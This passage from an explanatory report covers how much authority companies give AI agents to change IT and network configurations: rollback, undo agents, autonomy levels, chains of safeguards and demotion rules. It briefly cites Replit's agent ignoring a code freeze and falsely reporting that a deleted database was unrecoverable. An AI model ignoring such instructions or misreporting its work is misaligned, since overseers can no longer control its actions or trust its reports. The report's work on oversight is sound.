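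Engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network. The out-of-band network, a separate connection for emergencies, was down too, and many internal tools for investigating outages depended on the name servers. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down and the routers were hard to modify even in person. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet connections, measured an outage of more than seven hours.

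A staged change might have confined the damage to one part of the backbone. Timed commits might have restored the backbone within minutes, but they only revert configuration, and Facebook doesn't explain exactly what the command altered. The company concluded that tight security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. For most companies, an easier step is to test the emergency route with the main network switched off. This test matters even more if an AI agent is supposed to do the rollback, because an agent can't repair a lost connection to its own model if that model runs in another company's data centre.

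Facebook also had to restore traffic gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded anything from electrical systems to caches. Engineers used their experience from drills in which they take a whole data centre or region offline, though they had never held a drill for the loss of the entire backbone.

### What a rollback can't undo

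A successful rollback restores settings. Whether it also repairs the consequences depends on the change:

| Change | How to undo it | What remains | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| New radio channel on a wireless access point | Set the old channel | A few seconds of interruption | Reversible |
| Deleting a database that has a tested snapshot | Restore the snapshot | Downtime and the loss of recent data | Reversible at a cost |
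| Announcing a wrong route to other companies' networks | Withdraw the route | Traffic that went astray until the other networks updated | Reversible at a cost |
| Deleting a database that has no backup | None | Total loss | Irreversible |
| Opening private data to outsiders | Close the access | Any copies they made | Irreversible |

The route is in the middle group because the company can correct its own announcement at once but has to wait for routers it doesn't control to update. If the misdirected traffic contained secrets and someone recorded it, the change belongs in the last group.

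Deleting the database rule restores the earlier firewall configuration exactly, so the change looks like the first row, but deletion doesn't undo any access the rule allowed. If the rule was live from Monday to Thursday, somebody has to search the connection logs for guest addresses to find out whether a guest connected. If there are none, the exposure did no harm. If there are some, or the company kept no logs, the database team may have to change passwords and treat the data as possibly copied. The firewall may also let existing connections continue after the rule is gone, so the rollback has to close those too. A timed commit would have cut the exposure from three days to ten minutes, which greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

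Preparation can move a change to a safer group. Before deleting the old load balancer, an agent could take it out of service and leave it in place for two weeks. If customers still depend on it, they will complain while an engineer can still switch it back on. The agent then deletes it only once there is evidence that nothing needs it. The same approach works for accounts, disks and databases, though it means paying for them a little longer.

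Engineers should decide in advance which group each type of change belongs to, because an agent's assessment during an incident is unreliable. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly reported that a deleted database could not be recovered. It would be worse for an agent to wrongly report that a deletion could be undone.

### Agents that undo their own repairs

An agent that repairs a broken system by trial and error may leave it worse after each attempt. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system that undoes a failed repair before it tries another. Separate agents detect the failure, diagnose it, attempt a repair and, if necessary, undo the repair. A fixed program decides which of them runs when. STRATUS measures how bad the state *s* of the system is by

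μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service guarantees, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. A complete outage counts as infinitely bad.

STRATUS records the system's state before each repair. The repair agent can then run up to 20 commands, and no other agent may change anything while it does. If the severity, μ, is higher afterwards than before, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest. Otherwise, the repair stays. In one of the paper's examples, the severity starts at 15, rises to 24 when the agent takes a service offline and reaches 30 when it installs a bad version. STRATUS undoes these changes, which returns the severity to 15. In another example, the severity rises from 12 to 18 but ends at 9, so the repair stays.

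Each repair therefore ends at or below the severity at which it began, so a series of repairs can't end above the starting point. Chen and colleagues call this property transactional no-regression. It holds only between repairs, so users in the first example still experience the rise to 30. It also assumes that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly. To make this more likely, STRATUS blocks some destructive commands and makes others recoverable, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. The researchers acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when an action affects an application's own data or something outside the system.

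They tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench. All the results in this table use GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| System | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS with a single attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of solved problems from three to nine. The agent rarely succeeded when it started a new attempt without first undoing the last one. On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight of those problems, restarting the affected programs was enough to clear the alerts, but Chen and colleagues admit that restarting might not fix a lasting fault such as a misconfiguration.

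Thirteen problems are too few for a precise estimate. The 69.2% also comes from the best of five settings for the randomness of the model's output, and STRATUS solved between 33.3% and 56.4% of the same problems with the other four. Undoing and retrying also takes time. STRATUS needed about 14 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under 4 for the benchmark's own agent, and a real service might be down for all of that time. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, lists STRATUS's rollback among practices whose evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, so it is still unclear how well the method would work on a live system.

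STRATUS would also keep the wrong database rule. The rule sets off no alert, breaks no service guarantee and makes no machine unhealthy, so the severity μ doesn't change and the rule stays in place. A company could correct this by adding a heavily weighted term for broken invariants to μ. The connection attempt from the guest network would then raise μ, and the undo agent would remove the rule.

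## Deciding which changes an AI system may make alone

An owner who has to approve every change soon stops reading them closely. But if nobody approves anything, only automatic checks, canaries and rollback protect a company from a wrong change. The company therefore has to decide how much authority to give an AI system for each type of change. An agent that can safely choose wireless channels alone may still need supervision when it edits a firewall.

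### Four levels of authority

A company can choose between four levels:

1. Observe: the system reads settings, logs and measurements, and reports what it finds.
2. Advise: it drafts a change, and a person carries it out.
3. Act with approval: it applies the change itself once the owner has approved it.
4. Act within limits: it applies changes without asking, inside boundaries that software enforces, and people review the results and exceptions afterwards.

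Gartner (2026) proposes almost the same four levels, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a similar scale at Google. The numbering differs:

| Level | Gartner | Google | Controls that Gartner recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | 1 | L1 | Limited data access, usage logs |
| Advise | 2 | L1 | Accuracy tests, training on when to rely on the output |
| Act with approval | 3 | L2 | Approval of every action, audit trail |
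| Act within limits | 4 | L3 | Continuous monitoring, fast rollback, circuit breakers |

A circuit breaker here is a program that halts the agent when some measure crosses a threshold, such as more than five machine restarts in an hour. Google also has an L4, for systems that plan and adapt a series of repairs by themselves. A vendor that advertises "level 4" should therefore explain which scale it means.

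Gartner warns against applying the same controls to every agent. Heavy controls on a simple agent slow people down and push them towards unapproved tools, while light controls on a powerful one leave the company exposed. Gartner also distinguishes what an agent can do from what it can access. An agent that can only restart services could still do harm if its account works on every server, because one faulty loop could restart them all.

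The limits have to be enforced through the agent's permissions, because an agent can ignore an instruction such as Replit's code freeze. At Google, agents have their own identities instead of using an engineer's login, and they get access only when they need it.

### Assigning a level to each type of change

A company can assign the levels in five steps:

1. Define the type of change narrowly. "Change the channel of one wireless access point" is narrow enough to test, but "network changes" isn't.
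2. Estimate the blast radius of the worst change the limits would allow.
3. Decide whether the change is reversible, reversible at a cost, or irreversible.
4. Go through past failures of this type and count how many the automatic checks would have stopped.
5. Measure the system's error rate on this type, and use the upper end of the confidence interval.

The least favourable answer should set the level. A low error rate doesn't justify letting an agent delete data that nobody can restore. The results might look like this:

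| Type of change | Main consideration | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Channel of one wireless access point | Few users, and undone in seconds | Act within limits |
| Number of web servers, between 10 and 20 | The lower limit prevents a fall to five | Act within limits |
| Firewall rule for the database | Nobody can take back data that a guest has copied | Act with approval |
| Deleting a database | Possibly irreversible | Advise |
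| Data-centre fire suppression | Danger to people, and hard to test | Observe |

Ivanti, which sells software for managing companies' devices, recommends a simpler method that sorts changes by workflow. *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026) gives the example of an AI that restarts failed services and applies routine patches on its own, but needs a person to validate system-wide configuration changes and emergency responses. This method is easy to explain to staff, but changes in the same workflow can differ greatly in how many people and systems they affect. For example, a routine patch on one laptop affects one person, but it becomes a system-wide change if the AI applies it to every server at once.

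Google's control layer also assesses the risk of each action just before it happens, because the risk depends on current conditions. Moving traffic away from a group of machines, for example, might be safe on a quiet night but dangerous when the rest of the region is at peak load. If the risk is high or the live system looks abnormal, the layer reduces the agent's authority from L3 to L2 and requires an engineer's approval. At present, Google's repair agent acts alone in minor incidents and needs approval for critical operations.

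TM Forum, an industry body for telecom companies, focuses on whether companies can prove their AI is trustworthy. "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted," its executive Guy Lupo says in TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*. An agent may repair faults by itself even though the company can't show which agent acted, what it changed or whether it had permission. In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72% of telecom companies believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for this.

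TM Forum has launched a certification scheme that asks companies for evidence that their controls work. It also held a hackathon on a simulated telecom network, where the winning team built controls that stop an agent at preset limits and pass the decision to a person. Records of an agent's decisions are valuable after an incident, and a company needs them to calculate an error rate. But the records can be complete even if the decisions were bad, so a certificate can't replace step 5.

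### How many wrong changes get through

The effect of all the safeguards together is easiest to see in an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 changes a month and 40 are wrong. Automatic checks stop 70% of the wrong ones, owners stop half of the rest, and canaries stop half of what remains:

1,000 × 0.04 × (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 3

Three wrong changes reach the whole live system, an escape rate of 0.3%. If approval fatigue cuts the share of wrong changes that owners catch from 50% to 10%, the number that escape rises to 12 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 5.4. Fatigue often comes from the volume of changes to review, and if the system also made twice as many changes, 10.8 wrong ones would escape.

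This multiplication is correct only if the company measures each rate on the errors that actually reach that safeguard. It would be easier to test each safeguard separately on the same 40 errors, but that can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose 30 of the errors are conspicuous, such as deleted servers, and 10 resemble the database rule, which none of the safeguards catches. In separate tests, the checks stop 28 of the 40, the owners 20 and the canaries 20. These are the same rates of 70%, 50% and 50%, but all of the successes are among the 30 conspicuous errors. If the safeguards work independently on those 30, the number that escapes is

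30 × (2/30) × (10/30) × (10/30) + 10 ≈ 10.2

so about ten wrong changes get through each month, not three. Better canaries would barely help, because almost all the escaped errors are of the kind canaries can't see. An invariant that caught half of those ten would cut the total to 5.2.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues try to reduce this overlap by having one agent write a change and another write its tests, though both may still read the same incomplete request. A company can measure the overlap by planting known errors in a test system and recording which safeguards catch each one.

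There are few real figures on how well a whole chain of safeguards works. In Ivanti's survey of 1,500 IT professionals, 68% had seen AI hallucinations that could have affected operations, including 52% whose team caught the errors before they caused problems and 16% whose team didn't. These are percentages of people, not errors, so they don't show what share of errors gets past the safeguards.

### Why harm matters more than the count

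Three escaped errors a month could be trivial or disastrous. The next table splits the original three between types of change, again with invented numbers:

| Type of change | Changes a month | Expected escapes | Cost of each | Expected harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless channels | 900 | 2.5 | $200 | $500 |
| Firewall rules | 90 | 0.45 | $20,000 | $9,000 |
| Database deletions | 10 | 0.05 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |

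Database deletions account for less than 2% of the escaped errors but 84% of the expected harm. A company that eliminated every mistake with wireless channels would have a much lower escape rate but save only $500 a month. The average loss of $50,000 a month is also misleading for a small company, because it would actually lose $1 million about once every 20 months.

The high costs in the table are plausible. According to Data Centre Solutions' *Uptime publishes Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026), 57% of respondents in Uptime Institute's 2025 survey said their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000, and one in five put the cost above $1 million. These figures cover major outages from every cause, so a typical configuration error costs far less.

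### The case for more autonomy

Never letting an AI system make changes alone has drawbacks too. Cisco estimates that an organisation gets about 4,100 IT alerts a day, half of them about the network, and that one person can close about 21 a day. Handling the network alerts would take roughly 100 specialists, and a typical team has 5 to 15. Even if the real number of alerts is several times lower, a typical team couldn't handle them all.

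However, most of that work is reading. Cisco also reports that 45% of investigation time goes on false alarms, which an agent could handle with read-only access. The backlog is therefore a better reason to use AI than to let it change configurations.

AI tools can shorten repairs without permission to act alone, so slow repair does not by itself justify granting that permission. Cisco gives a mean repair time of 88 hours and a median of 12.5, so a minority of very long incidents raises the average. Google has reduced its repair times mostly by helping people investigate. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to contain an incident by 10% in a controlled comparison. AI-built dashboards, which gather the evidence and can also start prepared repairs, cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support.

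Letting an AI agent act without approval matters most when waiting for approval is expensive. Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute and the owner takes 15 minutes to answer, so waiting costs $15,000. The agent's repair has a 10% chance of being wrong, a wrong repair would add $50,000 of damage, and the owner would catch half of the wrong repairs. Approval then prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $2,500 of damage on average, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the agent should go ahead. If the fault is unfamiliar, the agent might be wrong half the time and a mistake might cost $1 million. If the owner still catches half of the wrong repairs, approval would prevent $250,000 of damage on average, and the agent should wait.

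This suggests that Ivanti's rule for emergencies is too broad. The 55% of its respondents who would never rely on AI without review in a high-severity incident are probably right about unfamiliar faults. But requiring approval could do more harm than a mistake would when the fault is known and the repair is tested and reversible.

In a May 2026 survey of 330 IT professionals by the analyst Bob Laliberte, 28.5% used AI for autonomous actions in networking, up from about 20% in his earlier surveys. Another 60% had AI make recommendations and then started the automation by hand (reported in TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma*, 2026).

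### Whether AI makes fewer mistakes than people

One argument for letting AI systems make changes alone is that people make more mistakes. Zeus Kerravala, an analyst at ZK Research, told Desmond that AI agents are "going to make mistakes, but a lot fewer than people will". He compares them to driverless cars, which have fewer accidents than human drivers. Researchers can make that comparison for cars by counting crashes per mile on similar roads, but Kerravala gives no equivalent figure for configuration changes.

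The commonly quoted statistics about human error don't supply one. Outshift by Cisco cites a Gartner figure that 80% of mission-critical outages "would stem from" people and process issues, with over half of those tied to change and configuration. The wording suggests an old forecast. Even if the figure is accurate, it is a share of outages, and people will cause most change-related outages as long as they make most of the changes.

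Uptime Institute's finding about the causes of human error gives Kerravala more support. Data Centre Solutions reports that failure to follow established procedures is the leading cause of outages due to human error. Software can follow a fixed procedure the same way every time. But unclear procedures are also a common cause, and an agent may misread those as a person would. Uptime also warns that more automation can cause different kinds of problems.

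The best available baseline for people is the FCA's finding that 1.6% of changes caused incidents in 2019, before companies had AI agents. The AI systems in the benchmarks look much worse. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most reliable model in the network tests, was wrong in 4% of the work it submitted. Asadli, Protogeros and colleagues found in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* that giving models verification and lookup tools improved their repairs by 12% and their safety by 17% on average. But they also report that leading models fail on large, complex faults and often introduce new errors. Twabi and colleagues likewise found "stark deficiencies" in four leading agents.

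This comparison is unfair to AI, because the FCA counted only the incidents that remained after firms tested and reviewed their changes, while the benchmarks include every error before any safeguard. In the illustration above, a system that was wrong 4% of the time had an escape rate of 0.3%, well below 1.6%. But comparing those two rates would be unfair to people, because many wrong changes never cause an incident that anyone notices. Kerravala could be right about routine changes, but the published data can't confirm it.

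A fair test would assign similar tickets at random to engineers and to the AI system, and give both the same documents, tools and safeguards. Reviewers who didn't know who made each change would then check the live state and record the severity of any error. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 1.6% to 0.8% with 80% power at the 5% significance level would require about 2,900 changes in each group, or nearly six months of work for a company that makes 1,000 changes a month. It would be worth adding a third group, made up of engineers who use the AI as an adviser, because that is the alternative most companies have.

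### Earning authority

An AI system should start with a trial in which it cannot make changes. It writes a plan for each real ticket, while engineers make the changes as usual without seeing its plans. The company then uses a digital twin to compare the effects of the AI's plans with those of the engineers' changes. A sensible next stage is the open loop that Cisco's telecom customers want, according to RCR Wireless, in which the AI recommends a change and a person checks it. This would be a poor first test because a reviewer who has seen the AI's answer may adopt its mistake.

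The trial has to produce a minimum record for each type of change, and the expected harm can determine how long that record should be. Suppose a company will accept an expected loss of *L* dollars per change and a mistake costs *C* dollars. The error rate then has to be below *L*/*C*. Since *n* trials without a failure rule out rates above about 3/*n*, the company needs

n ≈ 3C / L

trials without a failure. With *L* = $10, a wireless channel needs 60 clean trials and a firewall rule needs 6,000. At 90 firewall changes a month, live trials alone would take more than five years, so these changes should stay at the approval level.

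Tighter limits on the agent can shorten the trial period. If software lets the agent admit only small address ranges that the database's owner has listed in advance, the worst mistake might cost $1,000 instead of $20,000. The company would then need 300 clean trials, which takes just over three months, or less if it can use past tickets for some of them.

Some experts propose a single standard for all changes. In TechTarget's *Why AI in network operations requires human judgment* (2026), IBM's Jason Lovelace says 80% accuracy isn't enough for networks and that companies should think about "maintaining or improving on three nines", or 99.9%. If that means accuracy, showing that an AI meets it would take about 3,000 trials without an error. But three nines usually refers to availability, and allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year. A network could meet that target despite dozens of small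 mistakes, or miss it because of a single serious one.

Before an agent can act alone, Google requires sustained, statistically significant success on incidents that people have verified, though Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't publish the threshold. A repair counts as correct only if every detail matches the verified fix, including the program and its version. Part of the verified data comes from engineers who accept, correct or reject the system's suggestion of what fixed an incident. This saves them time, but if a tired engineer accepts a wrong suggestion, the error enters the data used to judge the agent.

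### Keeping and losing authority

EMA's *A Path Toward Trusting Agentic NetOps* (2026) expects network teams to notice through daily use whether an AI tool is improving. That may work for frequent errors, but errors that get past the checks are too rare to judge this way. If a team normally sees three a month and sets an alarm at seven, it has only a 39% chance of noticing in any one month that the rate has doubled, assuming the errors follow a Poisson distribution.

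Counting the errors that the automatic checks stop gives a faster warning. In the illustration, the checks stop 28 wrong changes a month. If the system started making twice as many mistakes, they would stop about 56. An alarm set at 40 stopped changes a month would catch this doubling 99% of the time and go off in about 2% of normal months. It would miss an increase in errors that the checks can't detect, so the company still has to investigate every error that escapes.

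If the override rate, the share of proposals that people reject or alter, falls from 10% to 2%, the agent may have improved or the owners may have stopped reading the proposals. Planting faulty proposals can show which is happening, because an attentive owner will still reject them.

The company should write its rules for demotion before it needs them. A serious escape, a count above the alarm level or a failed rollback could each automatically return a type of change to the approval level. Other types can stay at their current level unless they share the cause. If the agent relied on an outdated list of addresses, for instance, the company should demote every type that uses the list. Someone must also be responsible for deciding when to restore the agent's authority. In Ivanti's survey, 85% of IT professionals said every AI agent and workflow had a named, accountable owner, but only 42%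 said that accountability was clear.

Gartner forecasts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or retire autonomous AI agents because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident. Gartner sells advice on the subject and doesn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at the number. It is also unclear whether the 40% refers to all enterprises or only those with such agents. In a Gartner survey from September 2025, which Lefner cites, only 15% of 360 IT application leaders said they were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. Adoption would have to grow very quickly for 40% of all enterprises to have agents to demote or retire by then.

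A model update should also suspend the system's authority to make changes alone, even if nothing has gone wrong. Google tests its agents every night on recent real incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release a new version. A smaller company can do something similar with its stored test set. The old version keeps working while the new one drafts changes without applying them. The new version takes over a type of change only after it has met the minimum record for that type. If the vendor withdraws the old version before then, the new one starts at the approval level.
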